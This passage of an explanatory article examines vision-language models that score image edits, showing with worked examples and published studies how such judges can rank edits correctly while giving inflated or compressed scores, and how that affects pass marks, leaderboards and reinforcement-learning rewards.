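# Vision-language models as judges of image edits: correct rankings, miscalibrated scores

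## How a vision-language model scores an image edit

An image editing model takes a picture and a written instruction, such as "make the car blue", and returns an edited picture. Human judges of these edits are slow and expensive, so since late 2023 researchers have used vision-language models for much of the work. These models take images and text as input and produce text. A model acting as a judge gets the source image, the instruction and the edited image, and returns a verdict, usually a number. Public leaderboards report these scores, and developers use them to pick the best of several attempts at one edit. Developers also use them as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains an editing model to produce edits that score highly.

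A judge may rank a set of edits in the same order as people would and still score every one two points too high. The inflated scores do little harm on a leaderboard, where only the order counts, but a lot if a developer keeps every edit that scores above 7.

### The VIEScore method

Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *VIEScore*, set out the method that editing benchmarks still build on. The automatic metrics of the time compared the features that a neural network extracts from two images, or from an image and a caption, and gave a score without an explanation. One of them, CLIP-Score, runs from 0 to 1, but the average for any decent method fell between 0.25 and 0.35. Ku and colleagues instead gave a general-purpose model written rules and asked it for scores with reasons, which required no extra training. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, credit VIEScore with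 helping to establish this way of judging edits (MLLM, or multimodal large language model, here means the same as vision-language model).

The judge grades each edit in two steps. To score semantic consistency, it receives the source image, the edited image and the instruction, and gives two sub-scores from 0 to 10. The first is for success in carrying out the instruction, and the second is for overediting, where 10 means a minimal but effective change and 0 means a scene completely different from the original. To score perceptual quality, it receives only the edited image and gives two more sub-scores, one for naturalness (lighting, shadows, distances) and one for freedom from artifacts such as distortion, watermarks or odd body parts. With GPT-4V as the judge, quality scores for text-guided edits correlated better with human quality ratings without the source image and instruction (0.43)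 than with them (0.23).

The rules describe only the two ends of each scale. Nothing in them defines a 6.

If α₁ and α₂ are the semantic sub-scores and β₁ and β₂ the perceptual ones, the overall score is

O = √( min(α₁, α₂) × min(β₁, β₂) )

In words: take the lower sub-score in each group, multiply the two, and take the square root, which gives their geometric mean.

Suppose the source photo shows a red car in front of a white garage, and the instruction is to make the car blue. The editor returns a convincing blue car, but part of the garage door is now blue too, and one wheel is slightly warped. The judge gives 9 for success, 6 for overediting, 8 for naturalness and 7 for artifacts. Semantic consistency is therefore 6, perceptual quality is 7, and the overall score is √42, or about 6.5. A plain average of the four sub-scores would be 7.5.

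Ku and colleagues chose the minimum because they wanted an edit to meet every criterion. An editor that returns the photo untouched may earn 10 for everything except success, where it earns 0, so its overall score is 0. The drawback is that some of the judge's mistakes affect the overall score more than others. If the judge overlooks the garage door and gives 9 for overediting, the overall score rises from 6.5 to 7.9, but giving 10 instead of 9 for success would not change it.

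An editor's average overall score on a benchmark can be lower than the geometric mean of its average semantic consistency and perceptual quality scores. *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists OmniGen2's averages on GEdit-Bench as 6.72 for semantic consistency, 7.20 for perceptual quality and 6.28 overall, but the geometric mean of the first two is 6.96. The overall average is lower when each edit's overall score is calculated before averaging, because a failed edit then counts as zero regardless of its perceptual quality.

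### What people say about the same edit

Ku and colleagues checked the judge's scores against ImagenHub, a collection of human ratings of generated and edited images. Three raters scored each image 0, 0.5 or 1 for semantic consistency, and again for perceptual quality. The average of the three scores on either criterion can take only seven values, from 0 through 0.17 and 0.33 up to 1. The researchers divided the judge's 0–10 scores by ten to match the human scale.

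An average rating does not show how much the raters disagreed. A rating of 0.67 may mean that two raters gave full marks and the third gave nothing, or that one gave full marks and the other two gave middling marks. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was only 0.4 for these raters. The human score is therefore noisy, and a judge cannot be expected to match it exactly.

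On text-guided editing, human raters' overall scores correlated with each other at 0.42. The correlation with human ratings was 0.38 for GPT-4o, 0.25 for GPT-4V, and 0.03 for LLaVA, a small open model of the time whose scores also clustered on a few values. Most of the judges did worse on edits than on images made from scratch, partly because, as their written reasons show, they often missed small local changes and treated the source and edited images as identical.

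Other researchers collect human opinion in different forms. *MIEScore* (2026) uses separate human scores for visual quality, instruction following and attribute preservation, across 12 editors and 16 tasks. In *TRACE-Bench* (2026), which covers images made from several reference pictures, annotators answer the same yes-or-no checklist as the judge. In other studies, raters only choose the better of two edits or rank several. Score calibration means agreement between the judge's score and the average human rating of the same edit on the same scale, so choices and rankings can't be used to measure it because they don't include such ratings.

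### One edit at a time, two, or a whole group

VIEScore uses pointwise scoring, in which the judge sees one edit at a time and rates it on a fixed numerical scale. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *GEditBench v2* that editing benchmarks widely use this format.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two edits of the same image under the same instruction and picks the better one or declares a tie. Jiang and colleagues prefer this format, partly because its verdicts matched human preferences more often in their tests. It takes more work at first because the number of comparisons among n editors grows with n², but each editor added later needs only about n. Pairwise comparison also gives no absolute score, so when one of two dreadful edits wins, the verdict alone does not show that both were dreadful.

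In listwise judging, the judge sees a whole group of candidates at once. *WeLM-Image* (2026), a report on an image model of that name, describes an example from image generation rather than editing. In one training stage, the judge sees all the images made from one prompt together and checks each against the same list of criteria. One reason given is that calibration differs between separate calls to a judge, so images of the same quality may get different scores.

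A benchmark can turn pointwise scores into pairwise verdicts by picking the edit with the higher score. If both edits get the same score, the judge has not ranked them, and how the benchmark counts ties affects the result.

### Measures of agreement

For example, suppose four edits have average human ratings h of 2, 5, 6 and 9, and the judge's scores j are 5, 7, 6 and 8. Six measures come up often, and each gives a different value for these four edits.

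- Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line: r = Σ(j − j̄)(h − h̄) / √(Σ(j − j̄)² × Σ(h − h̄)²), where the bars mark averages. Here it is 0.89.
- Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an edit's two ranks and n is the number of edits. Here it is 0.80.
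- Kendall correlation looks at every pair of edits, subtracts the pairs in the wrong order from those in the right order, and, if there are no ties, divides by the total number of pairs. The judge has five of six pairs right, so the result is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.
- Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge orders as people do, here 5/6, or 83%.
- Mean signed error is the average of j − h. The four differences are +3, +2, 0 and −1, so it is +1.0, and the judge is on average one point too generous.
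- Mean absolute error is the average size of those differences with the signs dropped, here 1.5.

Spearman, Kendall and pairwise accuracy all measure ranking accuracy. Only the two errors depend on where on the scale the judge's numbers sit.

A judge's agreement with humans also depends on whether it is ranking editors or individual edits. Ku and colleagues used GPT-4V to rank eight text-guided editors by their average scores and got a Spearman correlation of 0.67 with the human leaderboard. For individual edits by the same editors, the correlation was 0.25. Averaging over 179 edits per editor cancels much of the judge's noise, so ranking editors fairly well is weak evidence that the judge can correctly order two particular edits.

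### EditScore and EditReward-Bench

Luo and colleagues wanted a judge that could supply rewards for training an editor. Commercial models cost too much for the number of calls needed, and open models were not accurate enough. So they fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-VL on scores from GPT-4.1 to build EditScore, a family of judges with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They had GPT-4.1 score the outputs of five editors, chosen at random for each instruction, on VIEScore's two criteria and give its reasons. Then they dropped the instructions that no editor could carry out and those where all the outputs scored about the same. EditScore writes its reasoning before its score and uses a scale of 0 to 25, which worked better in their tests than a scale of 0 to 10. It can also score the same edit several times and average the results.

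This training uses no human ratings. EditScore learns from GPT-4.1 which edits should get a 15, so if GPT-4.1 tends to score too high or too low, the smaller judge can learn to do the same.

Luo and colleagues built EditReward-Bench, a test set of human preferences between image edits. It covers 13 editing tasks, from removing an object to changing text in the image, and its outputs come from 11 editors of widely varying ability. For each set of five edits of one image, two raters sorted the edits into tiers, with ties allowed. If edit 3 is best, 1 and 2 tie for second place, and 4 and 5 tie for last, the ranking yields eight preference pairs, and the two tied pairs are discarded. The researchers kept only rankings on which both raters agreed completely, which left 3,072 pairs: 944 for following the instruction, 890 for consistency with the source image and 1,238 for overall quality.

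The filter makes the labels reliable, but it probably also favours pairs with a visible difference, so accuracy on EditReward-Bench may overstate how well a judge handles close calls. Even so, GPT-4.1 ordered 70.5% of the pairs correctly on overall quality, and GPT-5 75.5%. The largest EditScore model reached 70.3% with one pass and 76.3% when four passes were averaged. Qwen2.5-VL of the same size reached 62.1% before fine-tuning. Random guessing would get 50%. For these judges, "correct rankings" therefore means ordering roughly three pairs in four correctly. The benchmark cannot test score calibration because it contains preferences but no ratings.

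A second, unrelated benchmark has the same name. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) lists both and gives the second one's size as 1,500 pairs. It also adds a newer set, EditReward-Compass, of 2,251 pairs on which all five annotators had to agree.

### Judges and benchmarks in 2026

Huang and colleagues chose five judges for a recent audit: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.5-Plus, Kimi K2.5 and the VIEScore rules run on GPT-4o. Older judges are still in use. Jiang and colleagues use GPT-4o to score instruction following and visual quality, and PVC-Judge, which they trained themselves, to score consistency with the source image. *TRACE-Bench* uses Gemini 2.5 Pro because of its cost, after four judges each matched people on 85% to 88% of checklist answers. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for images built from several references, uses Gemini 3 Pro, which matched people on 85.3%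 of answers. Its Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was lower, at 0.642.

GEdit-Bench and ImgEdit-Bench, both from 2025, cover common editing operations, and Luo and colleagues called them widely used that same year. Newer benchmarks have longer instructions and finer criteria. *From Evaluation to Evolution* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WeGenEditBench, which has 2,740 test cases. For each request, the judge fills in a prepared checklist, noting the visual evidence and a deduction for every item before it gives any score from 0 to 5.

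One example shows how much the scoring formula has changed since VIEScore. An edit turned a pair of boots silver as requested but left a ceramic ornament unchanged. It scored 5 for preservation, 5 for visual quality, 2 for the goal of the edit and 0 for the skill specific to that task. The formula weights the goal at 0.6 and preservation and visual quality at 0.2 each, which gives 3.2, then subtracts 1.25 for the task-specific failure, leaving 1.95. Another benchmark with the same 0–5 scale but different weights would give this edit a different score, so a score can be interpreted only with its formula.

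*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports the highest overall score on ImgEdit-Bench for its own editing model, but labels the results "for reference only" because the judge's evaluations do not fully match human preferences.

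## Why a correct ranking does not make the scores correct

Spearman correlation, Kendall correlation and pairwise accuracy can all be perfect for a judge whose every score is wrong. The argument takes four steps.

1. All three measures use only the order of the scores.
2. A strictly increasing function f keeps the order: if a is less than b, then f(a) is less than f(b).
3. Replacing every judge score j with f(j) therefore leaves every rank and every pairwise verdict as it was, and all three measures keep their values.
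4. Adding a constant to every score is a strictly increasing function. So is multiplying every score by a positive number, even a very small one.

A judge can therefore have a perfect rank correlation even if its scores are all off by the same amount, however large, or compressed by any amount that keeps them distinct. These errors don't change imperfect rankings either, so a judge that orders 75% of pairs correctly still does so if three points are added to all its scores.

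Pearson correlation is only slightly more informative here. It falls when the relation between judge and human scores is curved, but it does not change when the judge's scores are all shifted by a constant or compressed evenly.

### Four edits and a pass mark

Suppose people and a judge rate four edits on the same 0–10 scale.

| Edit | People | Judge | Judge minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | +5 |
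| B | 4 | 8 | +4 |
| C | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| D | 8 | 9.5 | +1.5 |

The order is the same in both columns, so the rank correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.99. But the judge scores the edits 3.375 points too high on average, and it overrates the worst edit the most.

The straight line that best fits these points is

judge = 6.25 + 0.425 × human

A slope of 1 would mean that the judge separates edits as widely as people do. With a slope of 0.425, two edits that people score two points apart are only 0.85 points apart on the judge's scale.

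A developer who keeps every edit with a score of at least 7 keeps all four, but people would have kept only D. Subtracting the average inflation of 3.375 from each score lowers D to 6.125, so the developer keeps nothing. On the fitted line, a human score of 7 corresponds to a judge score of about 9.2, and a pass mark there would keep only D. The developer needs human ratings to find that pass mark, because it can't be worked out from the ranking alone.

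### Offset, compression, saturation and scatter

The judge's scores for the four edits contain two errors, an offset and compression, and either can occur alone. Scores of 5, 7, 9 and 11 on a longer scale would have an offset of three points and no compression. Scores of 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5 would have an average error of zero, but they would be too high for the bad edits and too low for the good ones. A mean signed error near zero is therefore weak evidence of calibration. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) reports such compression toward the middle in judges of answers to questions about images.

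Saturation happens when the judge gives the maximum score to edits that people rate differently. If people rate three edits 7, 8 and 9 and the judge gives each of them 10, the function that links human to judge scores is flat at the top, not strictly increasing. This also lowers ranking accuracy, because the judge has tied edits that people can tell apart, and no formula applied to the scores afterwards can separate them. A large offset on a bounded scale tends to cause saturation. With an offset of four points, an edit that people rate 8 would score 12, but the judge can only give it 10.

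Scatter is the error that remains after the best correction for offset and compression. In the four-edit example, it is at most 0.2 points on the judge's scale. When scatter is large, it puts edits in the wrong order. Compression alone doesn't change the order, but it makes these mistakes more likely. Suppose each of the judge's scores contains normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. For two edits that people place two points apart, a judge without compression gets the order wrong about 0.2% of the time. If a slope of 0.425 first shrinks the gap to 0.85 points and the random error stays the same size, the judge gets the order wrong about 11% of the time.

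### Calibrated scores and calibrated confidence

Papers on judges also use the word "calibration" for something else. Confidence calibration concerns how often a judge is right when it gives a certain probability of being right. Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, define it for a predicted label ŷ, a correct label y* and a predicted probability p:

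P(y* = ŷ | the judge gives ŷ probability p) = p

Among all the verdicts to which the judge assigns 90%, nine in ten should be correct.

Their judge, GPT-4o, chose the better of two images made from a text prompt, so the results are about image generation, not editing. GPT-4o's probabilities depend on how the question is worded, so the researchers asked the same question in several wordings and averaged the probabilities, with weights learned from a few pairs that people had already judged. The weights also depend on what the images look like. In one example, the wording that casts the judge as a landscape artist gets the most weight for pictures of fields and skies.

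They measured the result with expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after verdicts are sorted into bins by confidence. With ten wordings and 20 human-labelled pairs, the error was 0.260 for one wording chosen at random, 0.142 for a plain average of all ten, and 0.091 for the weighted average. Switching from the plain to the weighted average cut calibration error by about 36% but raised accuracy only from 80.4% to 82.0%.

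They also built pairs in which neither image should win, so that an ideal judge would be 50% confident. A single random wording gave an average confidence of 84%, and the weighted average gave about 70%. The plain average did better on this test, at 66%.

A judge can have well-calibrated confidence and poorly calibrated scores, or the reverse. Suppose a judge's probability of preferring one edit to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding three points to every score does not change that probability, so the judge's confidence can be perfectly calibrated while every score is three points too high. Conversely, a judge could match the average human rating of every edit and still report 99% certainty on pairs where it is right 70% of the time.

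A developer with calibrated confidence can accept the judge's high-confidence verdicts and send the others to people, but setting a pass mark requires calibrated scores. Slyman and colleagues suggest that, for ratings on a scale, their method could return an error interval instead of a confidence level.

### Picking the best of several edits

Best-of-N selection keeps the highest-scoring of several attempts at one request, so a strictly increasing distortion of the scores does not change which attempt it keeps. For text models, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy is always optimal for best-of-N selection, however close together its scores are. In the four-edit example, the judge picks D, as people would.

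Luo and colleagues tested best-of-N selection with EditScore on three editors, and the selected edits scored higher than single attempts for all three. OmniGen2 gained the most. Qwen-Image-Edit gained the least, which they attribute to training it had already received. But another model judge gave the benchmark scores, so this tests agreement between judges more than agreement with people.

The invariance argument covers distortions of the overall score, but when that score combines several sub-scores, an offset in one of them can change the order. VIEScore, for example, takes the square root of semantic consistency times perceptual quality. An edit that deserves 4 for consistency and 9 for quality should get an overall score of 6.00, and one that deserves 7 and 5 should get 5.92. If the judge adds one point to every quality score, the overall scores become 6.32 and 6.48, so the second edit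 ranks higher even though each sub-score still ranks the two edits correctly.

A rank correlation computed over a whole benchmark can also overstate how well a judge picks the best of several attempts. Best-of-N selection needs the right order among attempts at the same request, but a judge can achieve a high overall correlation just by giving harder requests lower scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured the difference with text. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scored answer to each prompt captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice.

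Ties were part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the scale's 101 points, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score about 67% of the time. Landesberg gives the example of four answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and its expected value is about 0.74. Best-of-N selection doesn't require correcting the scale first, but anyone using it should check how often answers tie for the top score.

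### Pass marks and data filters

The offset in a judge's scores can change whether an edit reaches a fixed pass mark. In *EditThinker* (2025), a vision-language model scores each edit, rewrites the instruction and sends it back to the editor. The loop stops when the geometric mean of the semantic and quality scores reaches 8, or after five rounds. With a judge like the one in the four-edit example, the loop would stop at an edit that people rate 4. If the judge scored too low instead, the loop would run all five rounds even when an earlier edit was already good enough.

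Filters on training data work in the same way, though different errors affect different filters. Luo and colleagues applied two filters to EditScore's training data. One removes impossible requests based on the best edit's score, so inflation lets some of them through. The other removes requests whose edits all scored about the same, based on the standard deviation of the scores. An offset doesn't change the standard deviation, but compression reduces it. In the four-edit example, the human ratings have a standard deviation of 2.24 and the judge's scores have one of 0.96, so a cutoff at 1 would discard the request even though people see large differences between its edits.

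A change that improves a judge's ranking can also move its scores across a threshold. In *Lost in Read-out*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied models that rate the quality of photographs. Each score is the difference between the model's logits for the words "good" and "poor" (logits are the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities). They rewrote a single neuron of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to bring its ranking closer to people's. Averaged over twelve prompts, the Spearman correlation on one set of photographs rose from 0.64 to 0.80. But the model's mean score also shifted, by between −7.6 and +9.8 logits depending on the prompt, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of "good" against "poor" by about 2.7. Li and colleagues had centred the scores when fitting the neuron, because adding a constant to every score does not change the Spearman correlation. They point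 out that the shift matters wherever an answer depends on a threshold.

### Averages on a leaderboard

Leaderboards compare editors by their average scores on the same tasks. Suppose the judge scores colour changes two points too high and text replacements half a point too low. These errors shift every editor's average by the same amount, so the differences between the averages stay correct. This holds only if the editors are given identical tasks and the judge makes the same errors for each editor.

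Compression is more dangerous. If the judge's slope on task t is bₜ, the difference between editors X and Y on that task is bₜ times the human difference. The leaderboard then gives more weight to tasks on which the judge spreads its scores widely, whether or not they matter more to anyone. Here is an example with two tasks:

| Task | People: X | People: Y | Judge's rule | Judge: X | Judge: Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
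| Colour change | 8 | 5 | 7 + 0.2 × human | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| Text replacement | 4 | 6 | 1 + 0.9 × human | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Average | 6.0 | 5.5 | | 6.6 | 7.2 |

The judge picks the right winner on each task but the wrong one overall, because it shrinks X's big lead on colour changes to 0.6 points while keeping most of Y's smaller lead on text. This kind of reversal can happen only if each editor wins at least one task. If X beats Y on every task, any increasing distortion that applies to both of them leaves X ahead.

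Using one curved scale for all tasks can also distort comparisons between editors. In the four-edit example, people would give an average of 5 both to an editor that produces A and D and to one that produces B and C. The judge's averages are 8.25 and 8.5, so it ranks the second editor higher because its edits are more consistent in quality.

Evidence for such reversals comes from text evaluation. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) compared five systems on 4,961 prompts and warned that raw judge scores can invert a ranking of systems. Confidence intervals based on those scores never contained the true average. Averaging over more prompts narrows the intervals but does not remove the bias, so a large benchmark can give a precise but wrong estimate.

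*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines a judge that treats two models' outputs differently. If an evaluator measures the judge's errors once and applies the same correction to both models, the corrected difference between the models can have the wrong sign and still look highly certain. The paper shows one such reversal on real data from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Similarly, a judge of image edits may score one editor's style more generously than another's. The offset in its scores would then differ between the editors and would not cancel when they are compared.

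### Rewards for training an editor

Reinforcement learning is less sensitive to an offset than a pass mark is. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, the editor makes a group of attempts at the same request and the judge scores each one. Luo and colleagues used groups of 12. Training then makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

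where rᵢ is the score of attempt i. Adding a constant to every score raises the mean equally and cancels. Multiplying every score by the same positive number also cancels, because the standard deviation changes by the same factor. With the human ratings from the four-edit example, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. With the judge's scores they are −1.43, −0.39, 0.65 and 1.17. The inflation of 3.375 points has vanished, and only the curve in the judge's scale still makes a difference.

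Whether the compression of the judge's scores cancels out of the advantages depends on the training method. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) finds that the three methods differ in what they do with the group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, which cancels the compression. Dr. GRPO does not, so a judge with a slope of 0.425 produces advantages less than half as large as they should be.

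None of these formulas corrects for ties. If the judge gives all 12 attempts a 10, every score equals the mean, and, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) explains, the group provides no useful signal. The problem grows as the editor improves, because more of its attempts reach the top of the scale. If the judge already gives the top score to edits people would rate 7, its scores do not reward the editor for improving from 7 to 9.

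Scale also matters when training combines several rewards. *MT-EditFlow* (2026), a method for multi-turn edits, uses one reward for following the instruction and another for preserving the content. If the raw scores were added, the reward with the wider spread would dominate, so the method computes a separate advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages.

### Spread against accuracy in the EditScore study

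By this reasoning, a judge with widely spread scores should be no better for GRPO than one with the same ranking and a narrow spread. Luo and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict this. They trained two versions of the 7-billion-parameter EditScore on the same edits, one with GPT-4.1's scores and the other with GPT-5's. They then used each version to provide the rewards for training OmniGen2, and had both GPT models score the resulting editors on GEdit-Bench.

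| | Labels from GPT-4.1 | Labels from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the labelling model | 0.705 | 0.755 |
| Standard deviation of its scores | 3.309 | 2.942 |
| Accuracy of the trained judge | 0.637 | 0.638 |
| Standard deviation of the trained judge's scores | 2.868 | 2.533 |
| Resulting editor, scored by GPT-4.1 | 6.375 | 6.292 |
| Resulting editor, scored by GPT-5 | 5.834 | 5.768 |

GPT-5 was the more accurate labeller, but training on GPT-4.1's labels produced the better editor. Luo and colleagues conclude that the variance of the reward can matter more than the accuracy of the labels. GPT-5 also judged the editor trained on GPT-4.1's labels to be better, so that editor's advantage was not simply due to GPT-4.1 favouring an editor trained on its own labels.

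The differences are small, at 0.083 and 0.066 points, and Luo and colleagues give no confidence interval for them. On the same benchmark, they report a difference of 0.282 (95% interval 0.108 to 0.452) between editors trained with EditScore as the judge and editors trained with an untrained Qwen model as the judge. An interval of similar width around 0.083 would include zero. Changing the group size, a routine training choice, also had larger effects. In a separate set of runs, the overall score fell from 7.21 with a group size of 12 to 7.07 with 8 and 6.90 with 16. Having two models score the editors does not remove this uncertainty, because both scored editors from the same training runs.

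The accuracy figures also weaken the conclusion. GPT-5's lead of five percentage points disappeared when the smaller judges learned from the labels. The two judges that supplied the rewards were equally accurate, so the experiment did not compare an accurate reward with one whose scores were widely spread. At most, it suggests that a wider spread helps when accuracy is equal.

Luo and colleagues see their result as support for Razin and colleagues, who proved that low reward variance slows training for text models. Variance is low when the reward barely separates the outputs that a model is likely to produce, which gives the model little guidance on which way to change. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer.

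To test this, Razin and colleagues took the reward that defined the right answer in their experiment and squeezed its values together without changing their order. The resulting reward had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111, but it trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model more slowly than a reward with 66% accuracy and a variance of 0.630. This shows that ranking accuracy alone does not make a good training signal. However, RLOO, the training method used here, subtracts an average of the other scores in the group but does not divide by the standard deviation. Luo and colleagues' version of GRPO does divide, which would cancel the effect of shrinking all score differences by the same factor.

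The spread of scores could still matter under GRPO because of noise. Two attempts get advantages of −1 and +1 whether the judge scores them 2 and 8 or 8.0 and 8.1, even if the gap of 0.1 is pure chance. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an "illusory advantage" and describes it in text-to-image training, where judges often give similar images nearly identical scores. The image model then learns to exploit accidental differences between scores. This would happen more often with a judge that compresses real differences while its random errors stay the same size.

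*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved text models when rewards were noisy and close together, but made little difference without noise. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) shows that the division can greatly overstate advantages, and suggests dropping prompts whose images all score about the same.

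Noise could plausibly explain the EditScore result, but the figures do not establish this. A wider spread may be partly noise, and two equally accurate judges may well have similar signal-to-noise ratios. A single standard deviation per judge also does not show how much of the spread comes from differences among attempts at the same request, which are the only differences GRPO uses.

The accuracy figures come from EditReward-Bench, which contains edits by 11 editors, but during training the judges compared only OmniGen2's attempts. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, one reward model ranked 76% of pairs from a general dataset correctly but only 59% of pairs from the model in training. Benchmark accuracy may likewise be a poor guide to how well the two EditScore judges ranked OmniGen2's attempts, so the better editor may have come from the judge that ranked them better. Training one editor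 on a judge's original scores and another on the same scores stretched without changing their order would separate the effect of spread from that of ranking.

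## Inflated scores measured against human ratings of edits

Few studies of image editing publish both a judge's average scores and people's average ratings of the same edits. *Human-Aligned MLLM Judges for Fine-Grained Image Editing Evaluation* (Liu, Weingord and colleagues, 2026) reports both in detail. The researchers randomly drew 100 source images with instructions from the HumanEdit editing dataset and had OpenAI's gpt-image-1 carry out each instruction. Twenty-five annotators then rated 20 edits each, so every edit received five ratings. The judge was GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI.

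Human raters and the model judge answered the same 12 questions about each edit on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Three questions concern image preservation, such as whether people and objects keep their identity. Six concern the quality of the edit, including its scale, texture and lighting. The last three concern instruction fidelity, which covers whether the edit matches the request, is complete and gives a plausible result.

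### Inflation by kind of edit

The judge's average score was higher than the human average for every kind of edit, but the gap varied widely. The gaps in this table are calculated from the unrounded averages.

| Kind of edit | Edits | All factors: people | Judge | Gap | Instruction fidelity: people | Judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 9 | 5.50 | 6.43 | +0.93 | 5.49 | 6.70 | +1.22 |
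| Remove | 34 | 5.99 | 6.12 | +0.13 | 5.97 | 6.43 | +0.46 |
| Replace | 18 | 5.61 | 6.44 | +0.83 | 5.74 | 6.59 | +0.86 |
| Action | 23 | 5.48 | 6.32 | +0.84 | 5.69 | 6.88 | +1.19 |
| Counting | 5 | 4.67 | 5.65 | +0.98 | 3.96 | 5.73 | +1.77 |
| Relation | 6 | 5.56 | 6.15 | +0.60 | 5.44 | 6.28 | +0.84 |
| All | 95 | 5.65 | 6.24 | +0.58 | 5.38 | 6.44 | +1.06 |

Counting edits change the number of objects in a picture. When rating whether these edits carried out the instruction properly, people averaged close to neutral (3.96), while the judge averaged close to "agree" (5.73). The benchmark contains ten counting edits, but the published averages are possible only if the comparison used five of them, so this gap is based on very little data.

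The two figures in the bottom row also use different averages. The all-factors figure weights every edit equally, but the instruction-fidelity figure weights every kind of edit equally, so five counting edits carry as much weight as 34 removals. If every edit is weighted equally, the fidelity averages become 5.67 and 6.55, and the gap shrinks from 1.06 to 0.88, which is still the largest of the three categories.

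The inflation also depends on the factor. Averaged over the kinds of edit, it is 1.19 points for identity preservation and 1.17 for plausibility, but 0.18 for seamlessness, which is how natural the border of the edited region looks. The judge scored higher than people on 67 of the 72 combinations of factor and kind of edit. Three of the five exceptions involve removals. The judge rated the seamlessness of removals 0.40 points lower than people did, which partly cancels its inflated scores for whether the object was properly removed. The small overall gap for removals therefore does not show that the judge is well calibrated on them.

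The inflation varies too much by edit type for a single offset to correct it. Subtracting the average inflation of 0.58 from every score would leave removals 0.46 points too low and counting edits 0.39 points too high. It would also reduce the judge's mean squared error by only 0.34 (0.58²), about a fifth of the total of 1.75.

Because the gap between the judge's scores and human ratings varies by kind of edit, the judge also gives a misleading picture of what the editor does well. People rated removals highest of the six kinds, but the judge put them fifth, ahead of only counting edits. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.26. Some of the groups are tiny and four of the human averages lie within 0.13 points of each other, so the order of the middle places could be due to chance. The drop in removals from first to fifth is harder to attribute to chance, since they are the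 largest group and people rated them 0.38 points above the next kind.

Liu and colleagues interpret their results as showing that the judge agrees closely with people, partly because they count a difference of less than one point as agreement. By a similar measure, 79% of the judge's scores fell within one point of the human score. This test is lenient because human ratings averaged 5.65 and varied by about a point, so a judge that gave every edit a 6 would probably do about as well.

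### A normalised table without the inflation

A table in the same paper gives average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.781 for humans and 0.785 for the judge. From these averages alone, the judge appears almost perfectly calibrated.

The table's human figures are the averages above divided by 7 (for removals, 5.99/7 is 0.856). The caption names the same prompt, so the judge's figures should also be its averages divided by 7, but they are not. That division gives 0.874 for removals and 0.884 overall, while the table lists 0.798 and 0.785. No simple rescaling produces the published numbers, and Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The judge's row may come from another run or setting. Until someone resolves this, the near-equality is poor evidence that the inflation is absent.

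Even taken at face value, the normalised table shows the judge scoring removals 0.058 too low and counting edits 0.063 too high, which is about 0.4 points on the original scale in each case. The two averages match because errors in opposite directions cancel, so the match does not show that the judge is calibrated.

### Whether the judge ranked the edits correctly

The judge in this study did not rank the edits well either. Across all factors, the correlations between its scores and the human scores were 0.25 (Pearson), 0.21 (Spearman) and 0.18 (Kendall). Two longer prompts raised the Pearson correlation to 0.28 and 0.32 but did not remove the inflation.

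Pairwise accuracy was worse, even though Liu and colleagues computed it only on pairs of edits that people had rated more than two points apart, which should be easy to judge. The judge got 44% of these pairs right, and between 40% and 52% depending on the prompt, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Ties may explain part of this. The judge gives whole numbers and its averages are near the top of the scale, so it must often give two edits the same score. The paper notes that pairs with ties are "typically excluded" from the measure, but if they counted as failures here, an accuracy below 50% would mean that the judge failed to separate many edits that people found very different, not that it tends to reverse the human order.

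These figures count against the idea that judges rank edits correctly and err only in the scores they assign. But one possible explanation would mean that at least part of the discrepancy is not the judge's error.

### One editor's narrow range of quality

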